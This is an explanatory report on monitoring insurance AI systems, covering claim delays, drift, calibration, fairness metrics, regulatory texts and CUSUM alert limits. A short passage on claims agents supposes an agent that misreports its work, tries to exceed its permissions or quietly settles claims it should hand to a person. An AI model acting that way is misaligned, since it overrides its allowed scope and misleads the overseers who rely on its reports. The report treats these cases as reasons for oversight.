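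The insurer's own procedures add to the delay. In an example from *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025), an insurer develops a model in 2024, using claims from 2020 to 2023, to set prices for 2025. During 2025 the insurer must decide whether to keep the model for 2026, but the latest full year of claims is 2024, before the model had priced any policies.

Insurers estimate the final cost of recent claims from what they have paid so far, often with a method called the chain ladder. If they have usually paid 60% of the final cost after one year, then \$6 million in payments points to a final cost of \$10 million. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) warns that past data becomes misleading when the settlement process changes. If an AI claims tool speeds up payments so that the insurer pays 75% in the first year, the same claims produce \$7.5 million in payments and an estimate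 of \$12.5 million. The pricing model will then seem to have undercharged, even though only the timing of payments has changed.

After many adverse decisions, the insurer never learns whether it was right. A patient who is refused an operation may not have it, so nobody learns whether it would have helped. An applicant whom a life insurer turns down may buy a policy elsewhere, and the first insurer never finds out how long that person lives. A customer who drops a claim after a fraud investigator calls may have been lying or may have given up on a valid claim. Wrong approvals eventually show up in the insurer's costs, but wrong denials look like savings, so an insurer that judges a claims tool by its financial results will tend to favour one that denies too much.

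An insurer can estimate how much fraud a detection system misses by investigating a random sample of the claims it did not flag. Suppose a system flags 100 of 10,000 claims and investigators confirm fraud in 30. The system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 30%. Its recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, also depends on how much fraud is in the 9,900 unflagged claims. If investigators check 300 of those at random and find 3 frauds, there are probably about 99 among the 9,900, and recall is 30 / (30 + 99), or about 23%. The insurer can also use the randomly checked claims to train the next version of the model, so that it doesn't learn only from claims the current version selected.

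Insurers can't rely only on input and output measures during the blind period. Solozobov tested such measures on 590,540 online card transactions, using a simple fraud model. One simulation relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate but left the transaction data unchanged. The observed fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%, yet all the input and score measures were identical to those in the unaltered data. This was inevitable, since changing the labels can't change the inputs, but it clearly illustrates concept drift that these measures can't detect. When Solozobov instead added noise to three inputs and left the fraud labels unchanged, the measures detected a change in every period. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) offers an efficient way to look for drift before outcomes arrive, but any method that uses only inputs and scores will miss concept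 drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. An insurer that suspects such drift has to get some outcomes early, for example by having experienced adjusters fully assess a random sample of recent claims.

### Comparing predictions with claims

An insurer can't tell from one customer's claims whether the price was right. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) points out that nobody can observe an individual's true risk. A driver with a 5% chance of an accident may have one this year even if the 5% was correct. Insurers therefore compare predictions with results across groups of customers.

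The actual-to-expected ratio divides the claims that occurred by those the model predicted. If each of 10,000 policies has a predicted 5% chance of a \$4,000 claim, the expected total is 500 claims costing \$2 million. If the actual cost is \$2.5 million, the ratio is 1.25, and the insurer has underestimated its costs by a fifth. It can find the cause by calculating separate ratios for the number of claims and their average cost. If there were 500 claims averaging \$5,000, these ratios are 1.00 and 1.25, so accidents are as frequent as predicted but repairs are more expensive.

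The ratio of actual to predicted claims is less reliable for small groups. When a model predicts 500 claims, chance will usually move the actual number by no more than about 9%. When it predicts 20, anything from 11 to 29 is unremarkable, so a ratio of 1.4 for drivers of one rare car may be due to chance.

Errors can also cancel out, leaving a ratio of 1 for the whole company. Suppose 1,000 customers have predicted claims of \$200 each and another 1,000 have predicted claims of \$600 each, while their actual claims average \$300 and \$500. Predicted and actual costs both total \$800,000, but the ratio is 1.5 for the first group and 0.83 for the second, so the second group is paying for part of the first group's claims. A model is calibrated if its predictions match the average result at every price level. *Model selection with Gini indices under auto-calibration* (2022) describes this as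 making each group of customers who pay the same price cover its own expected claims.

The model in this example still ranks the two groups correctly, since the second group does cost more. Ranking needs a separate measure, such as the Gini score, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Brauer and colleagues combine ranking and calibration tests in what they believe is the first study to look explicitly at drift in insurance pricing models. They replaced the real claims in about 678,000 French motor policies with simulated ones, so they knew every driver's true risk. They fitted a model that lacked some of the relevant information, as a real insurer's model would, and then changed the drivers' risks in a test set of 67,801 policies.

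In an experiment that raised every driver's claim rate by 10%, the ranking test detected no change because the order of the drivers stayed the same. The calibration test detected the rise and correctly classified it as a general shift, which an insurer could fix by adjusting all its prices, without rebuilding the model.

In another set of simulations, the claim rates of drivers over 30 rose with age. In the most severe version, the increase for a 60-year-old was 40%, and the Gini score fell from 0.289 to 0.255. In the mildest, the increase was 15% and the score fell to 0.268, a change that was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a perfect model's score would have fallen from 0.291 to 0.275 in the mildest version, so most of the fall came from the drivers becoming harder to rank, and a refit could have recovered little of it.

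Brauer and colleagues also found that a change in record-keeping can look like drift. When they split each policy's record into shorter periods, the model's predictions stayed the same but its Gini score fell to 0.277. This drop was more than half as large as the one caused by the mildest age change. They recommend combining each policyholder's records before calculating anything.

These simulations show which tests can catch which changes, but not how often real pricing models drift. There is little published evidence on that. *A Posteriori Risk Classification and Ratemaking with Random Effects* (2022) reports slightly fewer claims and a different pattern of losses for 2019 in one insurance dataset. It suggests that this possible drift helps explain why its newer models did no better than classical ones on the test data.

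*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a method for continuously monitoring calibration. The method can raise an alarm when calibration improves as well as when it gets worse, so someone has to look at the predictions and results to see which has happened.

### Fairness measures that can conflict

The IAIS lists several fairness measures that New York's financial regulator encourages insurers to use. One is the adverse impact ratio, which divides the rate of favourable decisions in a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, by the rate in a comparison group. Another common measure, not on that list, is the false refusal rate, which is the share of qualified applicants the insurer turns down.

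Suppose 100 people from a comparison group and 100 from a protected group apply for life insurance, and 80 of the first group and 60 of the second meet the insurer's health standard. A flawless system approves exactly those people. Its false refusal rate is 0% in both groups, but its adverse impact ratio is 60% / 80% = 0.75. To raise the ratio to 1, the insurer could approve 70 people from each group. It would then refuse 10 of the 80 qualified people in the comparison group, a false refusal rate of 12.5%, and accept 10 people in the protected group who don't meet the standard. A more accurate model can't remove this conflict between the two measures, because it arises from the difference in the share of each group that meets the standard.

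The adverse impact ratio is also available sooner than the false refusal rate. An insurer that knows its applicants' groups can calculate the ratio on the day it makes its decisions. To calculate the false refusal rate, it must know which refused applicants were qualified, and it may never find out. A sensible approach is to treat a low adverse impact ratio as a reason to investigate, and to have underwriters re-examine a random sample of refusals from each group. They should also question the health standard itself, since it may be unjustified even if the system applies it correctly.

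Prices raise a similar conflict. If one group's claims average \$400 and another's \$500, charging each group its own average gives both an actual-to-expected ratio of 1, but the second group pays 25% more. Charging everyone \$450 makes the premiums equal but changes the ratios to 0.89 and 1.11. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) also separates a group's premiums from what can be inferred about customers from their price class. If 90% of the customers in a class belong to one ethnic group, a customer's class is strong evidence of their ethnicity, but they pay nothing extra if the class's price is average.

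Statistics can't determine which fairness measure should take priority. The IAIS distinguishes unlawful discrimination from lawful risk-based pricing and leaves each jurisdiction to draw the line between them. The IIF objected to the IAIS's recommendation to use fairness metrics for high-risk systems, arguing that the metrics "are not, and should not be, defined", but the IAIS kept the recommendation.

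### Whether to collect protected data, and what monitoring is for

To calculate an adverse impact ratio by ethnicity, an insurer needs to know or estimate its customers' ethnicity. The Geneva Association asked the IAIS to withdraw its suggestion that insurers consider collecting such data. It warned that the proposal could create privacy risks, lead to inappropriate use of the data, and even introduce bias into AI models. The IAIS refused, saying that collecting the data is one of several ways to make sure systems are fair and helps insurers comply with regulations and account for their decisions. The final paper limits the suggestion to places where collection is legal and mentions an alternative, population data by postcode from sources such as the census.

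Postcode data protects privacy better but can hide much of a disparity. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of majority applicants and 70% of minority applicants in every postcode, so the true ratio is 0.78. A postcode that is 20% minority then has an approval rate of 86%, and one that is 60% minority has a rate of 78%. Comparing the two postcodes gives a ratio of 0.91, which makes the disparity look much smaller.

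For high-risk systems, the IAIS has the stronger case, because an insurer can't rule out a disparity it can't measure. But its reply did not address the privacy risk. An insurer could reduce that risk by making the questions voluntary, storing the answers where the pricing and claims teams can't reach them, and giving those teams only the totals for each group. However, people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer voluntary questions.

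GFIA also wanted the IAIS to emphasise that insurers monitor outcomes to ensure that a system is "operating as expected". The IAIS did not adopt this wording. Its paper gives a broader reason for monitoring, which is the risk of hidden proxies for ethnicity or gender.

An insurer should look at what happened to customers even when every technical measure is normal. Suppose an insurer expects its claims tool to deny 12% of claims, and the tool does so. It is operating as expected even if half of those denials are wrong. GFIA's wording would be harmless if the insurer's expectations covered correct and fair treatment. The IAIS suggests defining expected outcomes before seeing the results, which helps only if someone also checks that the expectations are good.

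### Measuring generative AI and agents

A generated summary or chatbot answer is harder to score than a premium. The Insurance Council of Australia told the IAIS that insurers can automate tests fairly easily for systems that produce numbers or categories, but not for subjective outputs. In its *Public consultation on draft Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence*, the International Actuarial Association requested specific indicators of robustness and guidelines on generative AI. The final IAIS paper applies its general governance measures to generative AI and suggests having a person validate the outputs, but it doesn't explain how to score them.

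The most direct method is to have people grade a random sample of the system's output. Suppose a system summarises 20,000 medical files a month and clinicians check 200 of the summaries. If 6 contain a serious error, the estimated rate is 3%, and the true rate is probably between about 1.4% and 6.4%. The graders need the original files, because a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter can still read well. They also need written rules on what counts as a serious error, and a second person should grade some of the same summaries to show how far the graders agree.

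Some chatbots state how confident they are in an answer, and an insurer can check whether those figures are well calibrated. The IAIS gives the example of a chatbot that tells a customer it is 85% confident in an answer and offers to connect them to an employee. If staff check 200 answers given with 85% confidence and find 150 correct, the chatbot is right only 75% of the time, and customers are relying on it too much.

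Human grading is slow, so an insurer may have a second language model grade every output. This grader makes mistakes as well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are bad, and the grader catches 80% of the bad ones but also flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 40 bad summaries and about 48 good ones, which suggests an error rate of 8.8% when the true rate is 5%. The insurer can correct the estimate if it knows the grader's own error rates:

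true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With the unrounded share of 8.75%, this gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05. The correction works only while the 80% and 5% remain accurate, so people must also grade a sample, and grade a new one when either system changes. Two systems built on the same language model may also make the same mistakes, and the grader will then miss the errors that matter most.

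Fixed test sets can show what an update has changed. The World Federation of Insurance Intermediaries gave the IAIS a simple test case, a driver with ten accidents in the past year, for whom the system should raise the premium or refuse cover. Insurers should rerun such cases after a vendor's updates and after their own changes to a system's instructions or the documents it searches. They should also check which answers changed, not only the total score. If a chatbot answers 460 of 500 questions correctly before an update and 462 after it, the update may have fixed 22 answers and broken 20, all of which could concern flood cover.

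A test set loses value if staff keep adjusting the instructions until every case passes. It helps to keep some cases back for a final check and to add new ones from complaints and overrides. The insurer should report results for the old and new cases separately, since a lower score might only mean the new cases are harder.

When an AI agent carries out a series of steps, the insurer has to measure the result of the whole task. If an agent takes ten steps to settle a claim and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 90% of claims without a mistake (0.99^10). Graders should compare the payment in the insurer's accounts with the policy and the evidence, because the agent's report may be wrong. The insurer should also count how often the agent tries to exceed its permissions and how often it hands a case to a person. If handovers fall from 8%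 to 2% of cases after an update, the agent may have become more capable, or it may have started settling claims it should have passed on. Graders can find out which by reading a sample of the claims the agent didn't hand over.

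## Continuous or periodic monitoring: the rules and the dispute

How often an insurer should monitor an AI system depends partly on what it is measuring. It can count missing data every minute, but it may wait more than a year to learn the final cost of a claim. Continuous monitoring runs all the time, usually through automated measurement with alerts, while periodic monitoring takes place at set intervals, such as every month or quarter. In risk-based monitoring, the depth and frequency depend on the harm the system could do. People who favour a risk-based approach usually oppose a general duty to monitor continuously, but an insurer following that approach may still decide that a particular system is risky enough to monitor all the time.

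### Frequency in the main rules

The table compares the EU's AI Act, EIOPA's 2025 Opinion on AI governance, the NAIC's model bulletin, a Colorado regulation, a New York circular letter, a Canadian guideline and the final IAIS paper. None sets a maximum time between measurements.

| Text | Legal force in December 2026 | Timing of checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26, for companies that use a high-risk system | Binding law, but the duty starts on 2 December 2027 | Monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" |
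| EU AI Act, Article 72, for companies that provide one | Binding law, with the same start date | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime |
| EIOPA's Opinion (August 2025) | Guidance, addressed to national supervisors | Monitor and audit outcomes regularly |
| NAIC model bulletin (2023) | Guidance, in the states that have adopted it | Test and retest "as necessary" |
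| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 (2023) | Binding | Ongoing monitoring that accounts for model drift, and a yearly review of the whole framework |
| New York Circular Letter 7 (2024) | Guidance on how the state reads its existing laws | Test before launch, "on a regular cadence thereafter" and after material changes |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 (2025) | Guidance, effective from 1 May 2027 | Scale monitoring to the model's risk rating |
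| IAIS application paper (July 2025) | Guidance | Testing "could be an ongoing process", with a frequency that reflects the system's impact |

The AI Act divides monitoring between the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A life insurer that buys an underwriting model is a deployer and must monitor the model according to the vendor's instructions. If those instructions are vague, so is much of the insurer's duty, which is another reason to negotiate good contract terms. If the insurer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend its use. A life insurer that builds the model itself is also the provider, and needs a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the model's performance.

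Article 72 uses the word "continuous" to describe compliance, not monitoring. The provider must gather enough data to judge whether the system continuously complies with the Act, and its monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risks. Monthly figures might be enough for a model that changes once a year, but probably not for one that changes every night.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

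Even then, the Act may change little for many European insurers. The IAIS notes that the Act contains limited exceptions for companies subject to Solvency II, the EU's rules on insurers' capital and governance. One exception treats a deployer that follows the governance rules in EU financial law as having met its monitoring duty under Article 26. An insurer will therefore learn more from its supervisor than from the Act about how often to check a life insurance model bought from another company.

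EIOPA's Opinion covers systems that the Act does not treat as high-risk, such as motor pricing models and most claims tools. It creates no new law, and national supervisors decide how to apply it. The European Financial Congress in Poland, which commented on the IAIS paper, was already worried about overlapping rules and said that another layer of guidance could leave insurers unsure about compliance and put them at a disadvantage to other companies.

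In the United States, the NAIC's bulletin has no force until a state adopts it. Alaska, Arkansas, Connecticut and Delaware are among the states that have (NAIC, 2026). Even there, the bulletin only explains what regulators expect under existing laws, such as those against unfair trade practices, and insurers may show that they comply in other ways. The phrase "as necessary" leaves the timing of tests to the insurer. An examiner can still ask why the insurer thought a yearly test was enough, because the bulletin ties controls to the risk for consumers.

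Some states have gone further. Colorado's regulation first covered life insurers that use external consumer data, such as credit records, and the models that rely on it. The state extended it to private motor and health insurers in 2025. In early 2024, lawyers writing on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, already expected Colorado to add rules on testing the use of external consumer data. New York's proposed circular letter emphasised checks before launch. *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers* (Bailey, 2024) reported that the state expected predictive models and variables to be tested for fairness in advance. The final letter also expects later tests, at regular intervals and when something important changes.

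Connecticut adopted the NAIC's text and added an annual certification, according to *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024), a summary by the law firm Day Pitney. Insurers must certify their compliance every year, but the certification requirement does not specify how often they must test their models. An insurer could certify based on nightly measurements or a single test each year. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December that the state now proposes ongoing testing and that insurers would also need ways to halt unauthorised AI actions.

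"Ongoing" is the most common word in these texts and one of the least precise. It can describe a test that runs every night or one that an insurer repeats every January. A regulator that wants nightly testing should say so, because an insurer under cost pressure can reasonably choose annual testing.

### How the IAIS softened its advice

The dispute over monitoring frequency can be followed in the IAIS's published draft and its replies to critics. The *Draft Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2024) had two paragraphs on robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working well in difficult or changing conditions. The IIF called them "too prescriptive" and complained, correctly, that the word "should" appeared nine times. It wanted the IAIS to make clear that the guidance was meant to help insurers, not bind them. The final paper changed seven of those nine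 uses.

| Subject | Draft, November 2024 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment of performance | "should" | "may wish to" |
| Measures that fit the system's purpose and limits | "should" | "could" |
| Metrics that fit the data and context | "should" | "could" |
| Nine further kinds of test | "should also consider" | "may also wish to consider" |
| Robust systems handling stress | "should" | "should" |
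| Compatibility tests covering all connected systems | "should" | "should" |
| Robustness testing as an ongoing process | "should" | "could" |
| Adapting the strategy as technology evolves | "should" | "may wish to" |
| Defining expected outcomes in advance | "should" | "could" |
| Matching the rigour and frequency of tests to impact | no such sentence | "should" |

The two remaining uses of "should" do not concern the frequency of testing. But the IAIS added a "should" to the sentence about matching the frequency of tests to the system's potential impact. The final text therefore recommends risk-based testing but only permits ongoing testing. It also states that riskier systems may need deeper tests and more monitoring.

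The change matters less than it would in a law, because insurers had no duty to follow the draft either. When Japan's General Insurance Association objected to "should" elsewhere in the paper, the IAIS replied that the word meant a recommendation for supervisory practice. Still, a supervisor can much more easily ask an insurer why it ignored a recommendation than why it did not do something it "may wish to" do. The IIF had complained of "quasi-requirements" throughout the draft, and the change removed most of them from this passage.

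The IIF won insurers more freedom over how and when they test, but the softer wording doesn't excuse an insurer that does no monitoring. The final paper still says that senior managers should set up procedures for monitoring AI performance, detecting bias and correcting problems promptly. It also cites an IAIS core principle under which insurers manage their risks "in an ongoing and integrated manner". Supervisors are meant to build the core principles into their own rules.

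The IAIS also softened its wording on automated alerts. The draft said insurers "should" set them up to detect large deviations in a system's behaviour. The IIF objected that this was "far too prescriptive", since a control that suits a large insurer's riskiest system won't suit every system and every insurer. It also asked what the IAIS meant by the term, but the IAIS did not define it. The final paper says that alerts "may" help, and that insurers should decide whether they are suitable based on the risk and scale of their systems.

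"Continuous monitoring" survived only in the advice on cyber security. The paper suggests watching continuously for anomalies that could reveal an attack, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The case for continuous monitoring is especially good here because an attacker who knows an insurer's schedule can wait until a quarterly review has just finished, whereas changes such as rising repair costs happen regardless of the schedule. Even so, the IAIS says only that security measures "could involve" this.

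The draft's other mention of continuous monitoring, which concerned bias, was in a list of ways to build fairness into a system. The IAIS deleted the list to avoid repeating other parts of the paper. Most of the list did repeat them, but the final section on outcomes only invites insurers to consider dashboards that track fairness measures for different groups of customers over time. The IAIS also cut two sentences from the passage on robustness that told insurers to make sure a system works well for different demographic groups and to detect and address bias. The final paper still recommends fairness metrics for high-risk systems, but it asks for somewhat less on fairness than the draft did.

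### The case for continuous monitoring

Software can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Suppose a claims tool handles 2,000 claims every working day, and a faulty update makes it wrongly deny 1% of them, affecting 20 people a day. If the insurer reviews the tool once a quarter and the fault appears just after a review, it will affect about 1,200 people before the next one. With weekly reviews, it would affect about 100. Some of the people denied will have put off treatment, and a later payment can't undo the delay.

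Speed matters less when the insurer can correct most of an error with refunds, as it can with an overcharged premium. The argument from scale is therefore strongest for decisions that are both frequent and hard to reverse.

A second reason is that some models update themselves. A fraud model that learns every night will go through about 90 versions between quarterly reviews, and the people who approved the first version will not have seen the others.

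This reason applies to fewer systems than the draft IAIS paper implied. The draft described AI systems in general as able to update themselves continuously, and the IAIS corrected this after the NAIC pointed out that only some can. Many insurance models stay unchanged until someone refits them, so the sensible time to check them thoroughly is before the new version goes live. Checking an unchanged formula every hour would reveal nothing new about the formula, though the customers it is applied to may still change.

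An insurer can't schedule a review around a change that a vendor makes without notice. Rerunning a fixed set of past cases reveals many such changes, and once the insurer has automated the test, running it every night costs little more than running it every month. That is a good argument for testing vendor systems automatically and often, but it doesn't show that people need to re-examine those systems every night.

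The organisations that asked the IAIS for something close to continuous monitoring wanted different things. The International Actuarial Association wanted the paper to name indicators that insurers should track to assess robustness and safety "continually", and others to assess fairness continuously. Software teams increasingly use tools that automate how they test, release and monitor models, and the association also suggested that standard reports from these tools would give supervisors faster insight. The IAIS found the indicators useful but too detailed for its paper.

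ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that writes audit criteria for AI systems, argued more from the customer's side. It wrote that "bias mitigation must be a constant effort", because AI systems often make existing human bias worse. It also recommended overseeing drift to determine when a system has deviated in a way that matters. In response, the IAIS added a sentence about identifying deviations that may affect performance or fairness. This was one of the few changes that made the passage on robustness more demanding, although the new sentence is in the list of tests that insurers "may wish to consider".

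The World Federation of Insurance Intermediaries, which represents agents and brokers, wanted a control mechanism that checks whether a tool's results match expectations and stay consistent, and that makes any sudden deviation visible. The federation did not say how quickly this must happen, but a yearly review would be poorly suited to detecting sudden changes.

### The case for periodic, risk-based monitoring

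The IIF made the most detailed case against a general expectation of constant testing. It argued that insurers can test many AI systems within the frameworks they already use for other models. It said companies should be free to decide how to adapt those frameworks when generative AI or a riskier use, such as fully automated claims processing, requires it, with guidance from supervisors if needed. It also warned that so many detailed expectations about one technology could distract some companies from bigger risks.

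The point about existing frameworks is only partly convincing. Advice to test models well should add little work for an insurer that already does so, and it is useful to one that doesn't. The IIF answers that restating old duties in slightly different language is a burden, since compliance staff then have to reconcile the two versions. That is a fair criticism of how supervisors write guidance, but it is no reason to test less often. The warning about distraction is stronger. An insurer's experts have limited time, and re-examining a document search every week leaves them less of it for the claims tool.

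The most obvious objection is cost, which the World Federation of Insurance Intermediaries also raised. It told the IAIS that developing, using and supervising AI are all very expensive, and it feared that supervisors would apply guidance written for large insurers to small intermediaries. The federation wanted sudden deviations to be visible, but it also wanted duties to be proportionate to a firm's size. The two are compatible if small firms can make sudden deviations visible cheaply.

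Automated measurement has a high fixed cost and a low running cost. If a monitoring system costs \$100,000 a year, that is 20 cents per customer for an insurer with 500,000 customers and \$20 per customer for one with 5,000. The cost of human work rises with how often it is done. If a full reassessment of a model takes 30 working days, doing it quarterly takes 120 days a year and doing it monthly takes 360. Cost is therefore a strong argument against automated tools at small companies and against very frequent reassessments at any company. It is a weak argument against automated measurement at a large insurer, which can run the same program every night for almost nothing.

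A small insurer's customers need as much protection as anyone else's, because losing a month of treatment does a patient the same harm whatever the company's size. A small insurer has good reason to use a cheaper method, but not to leave long gaps between checks. If its tool recommends only 40 denials a month, a clinician can read them all, and the company has little need for a dashboard.

Checking a measure more often also produces more false alarms if the measure varies by chance, and staff who investigate a dozen false alarms may ignore the next one. But an insurer can collect data every day without raising an alarm every day. For instance, it can combine a week of denials before comparing them with the usual rate. False alarms come more from badly chosen alert limits than from frequent measurement.

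Some measures cannot be monitored continuously. Outcome monitoring based on final claim costs will remain periodic whatever regulators require, and a daily actual-to-expected ratio may mislead managers who mistake a few early claims for a trend. This makes the faster measures more valuable, since they are all the insurer has until final costs are known.

Stable models often need fewer checks. An insurer can justify longer intervals by showing that a model's results have been steady, but not just by showing that nobody has edited the code. A formula can stay the same while repair costs rise and its prices become wrong. Japan's General Insurance Association made a related point to the IAIS, that data which was correct when a model learned from it may become incorrect as times change, so its accuracy and validity need checking for this too.

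Risk-based monitoring also has a weakness, because the insurer rates a system before it has much evidence and then gathers little more if the rating is low. If that rating is wrong, nobody may find out for years. A few inexpensive automatic checks on every system that affects customers, including those rated low-risk, would reduce this danger.

### Automated measurement and human reassessment

Much of the dispute comes from using "continuous monitoring" for two activities. One is automated measurement, in which a program counts things such as missing data, denials by type of treatment, or changed answers on a fixed set of test cases. The other is human reassessment, in which people ask whether the system is still suitable, whether its results are right, and whether the insurer should keep using it. Insurers can run the measurements continuously but can reassess the system only periodically.

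For the medical claims tool in the earlier example, a program could compare denial rates with their usual levels every night. If the rate for physiotherapy jumps from 10% to 16%, the program can report the jump, but it can't determine whether the extra denials are wrong. The vendor may have fixed an error that let invalid claims through, so a clinician has to read some of the files. A clinician who reads 100 files every quarter can also judge whether the usual 10% is justified, which the program can't, but may not learn of the jump until two months after it happens.

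The arguments for continuous monitoring mostly support automated measurement. Rapid harm, nightly updates and unannounced vendor changes are reasons to detect changes quickly. The arguments for periodic monitoring mostly concern reassessment, which is expensive and often has to wait for outcomes. An insurer can accept both by measuring the system automatically as often as it makes decisions, and reassessing it at intervals that depend on risk, after important changes, and whenever a measurement raises concern.

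Several commenters had already combined the two approaches. ForHumanity wanted constant work on bias but agreed that the scope and nature of audits should depend on risk. New York's letter comes close to a good rule for reassessment because it combines regular tests with tests after material changes. Its weak point is unreported changes. If an insurer tests every six months and a vendor alters the system in the second week without telling the insurer, any resulting fault could remain in place for more than five months. Automated measurement between tests would shorten that period.

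The distinction doesn't settle the whole dispute, because the IIF objected to automated alerts as well as to prescriptive testing and would still oppose a rule that required automated measurement for all systems. Its objection is right for systems that never affect a customer, but much weaker for high-risk systems at large insurers. The alerts add little expense compared with the harm they can prevent, and the IIF itself accepted that many large, sophisticated insurers may put such controls in place for their riskier systems. The remaining question is whether a supervisor should recommend these controls or leave the choice to the company. The IAIS left it to the company, but Connecticut's proposal for ongoing testing suggests that at least one supervisor would now prefer to ask for more.

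The IIF also doubted that insurers should always have to monitor for bias. It argued that discrimination laws already give insurers a motive to do so in most cases, and it saw no reason to require monitoring for kinds of bias that the law does not forbid. The IAIS replied that its paper focuses on unlawful bias. The IIF's argument works for characteristics that no law protects, but for legally protected ones such as ethnicity or sex, an insurer has to measure a difference between groups before it can judge whether that difference is lawful.

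The parties also disagree on who should carry out the reassessment. ForHumanity wanted independent audits of AI systems, but the IAIS refused to propose them because it considered them disproportionate. It said instead that audit processes should support governance and that external auditors may wish to look at AI as part of their existing work. For most systems, the insurer's own staff can carry out the reassessment if they are independent of the team that built or runs the system. For a tool that denies medical claims, an occasional outside audit seems worth paying for, because the insurer saves money whenever the tool wrongly denies a claim.

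Generative AI makes measurement harder to separate from reassessment, because a person may have to read a medical summary beside the original file to score it. If measuring takes human time, doing it continuously is expensive, and the insurer has to choose between continuous and periodic monitoring. It can have a second AI model grade every summary and have clinicians check a sample each week, but it then relies on the second model for the summaries the clinicians don't read.

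## Setting the schedule and alert limits, and acting on a warning

A program can measure an AI system every night, but the insurer must decide in advance on an alert limit, the value of a measure beyond which staff must investigate or intervene. A lower limit reveals faults sooner but causes more false alarms, in which the measure has moved only by chance. The right limit depends on how many cases each figure is based on, how much harm a day's delay does and how much work an investigation takes.

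### Daily, monthly and quarterly checks compared

Suppose a health insurer's AI tool handles 2,000 claims every working day and denies 200 of them. Clinicians audit a random 20 of those denials and normally find that 4% are wrong. A faulty update then doubles the rate to 8%, so the tool wrongly denies 8 more claims a day.

A common alert limit is three standard errors above the normal rate. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the rate in a sample. For n audited denials and a normal wrongful-denial rate of 4%, it is √(0.04 × 0.96 / n). With 20 denials, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, so the limit is about 17%, or 3.4 wrongful denials, and 4 wrongful denials trigger an alert. With a month's 400 denials, the standard error is about 1 point, so the limit falls to 6.9%, and 28 wrongful denials trigger an alert.

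| Check | Alert sounds at | Chance of an alert per check, at 8% | Average wait in working days | Extra wrongful denials by then | False alarms, at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, 20 files | 4 | 7% | 14 | about 110 | about 2 a year |
| Monthly, 400 files | 28 | 79% | 25 | about 200 | 1 in 24 years |
| Quarterly, 1,200 files | 69 | 99.9% | 60 | about 480 | about 1 a century |

These figures come from the binomial distribution, with 20 working days in a month and 250 in a year. They assume that the clinicians judge every file correctly, that errors occur independently and that the fault appears all at once, just after a check. If the fault appears halfway through a quarter, half of that quarter's files predate it, so that quarter's check has only about a two-in-three chance of catching it.

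Each daily check has a 93% chance of missing the fault, but daily checking still finds it soonest because the check runs so often. It requires no extra audits, since the clinicians read 20 files a day in all three cases. Under the quarterly rule, their findings go unread for up to three months.

The drawback of the daily check is its false alarms. Lowering its limit from 4 wrongful denials to 3 would cut the average wait for a warning from 14 days to 5, but the insurer would then investigate about 11 false alarms a year.

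### Keeping a running score

The daily check ignores everything that happened the day before. Three wrongful denials a day for a whole week would be extraordinary at a 4% error rate, yet they would never set off an alert at 4. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by keeping a running score. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives the formula for outcomes that are either right or wrong:

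new score = max(0, old score + x − k)

Here x is 1 if the audited denial was wrong and 0 if it was right. The constant k depends on the normal rate and the rate the insurer wants to detect:

k = −ln(0.92 / 0.96) / ln((0.08 × 0.96) / (0.04 × 0.92)) = 0.0426 / 0.7357 = 0.058

Each wrongful denial therefore adds 0.942 to the score and each correct denial subtracts 0.058, but the score never falls below zero. Over 100 denials at a 4% error rate, the changes add up to about −1.8, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 8%, they add up to about +2.2, so the score climbs until it passes the alert limit.

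The insurer can set that limit so that it produces the same number of false alarms as any of the simpler checks. The table compares the average waits, using a standard approximation for the CUSUM.

| False alarms | Simple check | Its average wait | CUSUM limit | CUSUM's average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 a year | Daily | 14 days | 4.7 | 8 days |
| 1 in 24 years | Monthly | 25 days | 9.7 | just under 20 days |
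| About 1 a century | Quarterly | 60 days | 11.8 | 24 days |

With the same 20 audits a day, the CUSUM is faster in every row. Doubling the audits to 40 a day while keeping to two false alarms a year would shorten the wait from 8 days to about 5, but the clinicians would have twice as many files to read. The CUSUM also detects smaller faults sooner. If the error rate rises only to 6%, the score takes about 20 days to reach 4.7, while the daily check takes about 35 days to raise an alarm.

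Statisticians have strong theoretical grounds for preferring this method. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that the CUSUM is optimal for the size of change it is designed to detect. *Sample size and the Binomial CUSUM Control Chart* found a significant gain from updating the score after every case instead of in batches. In the escalator maintenance records examined in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025), a CUSUM had clearly signalled a change by the 16th observation, while a chart that judged each observation separately never did.

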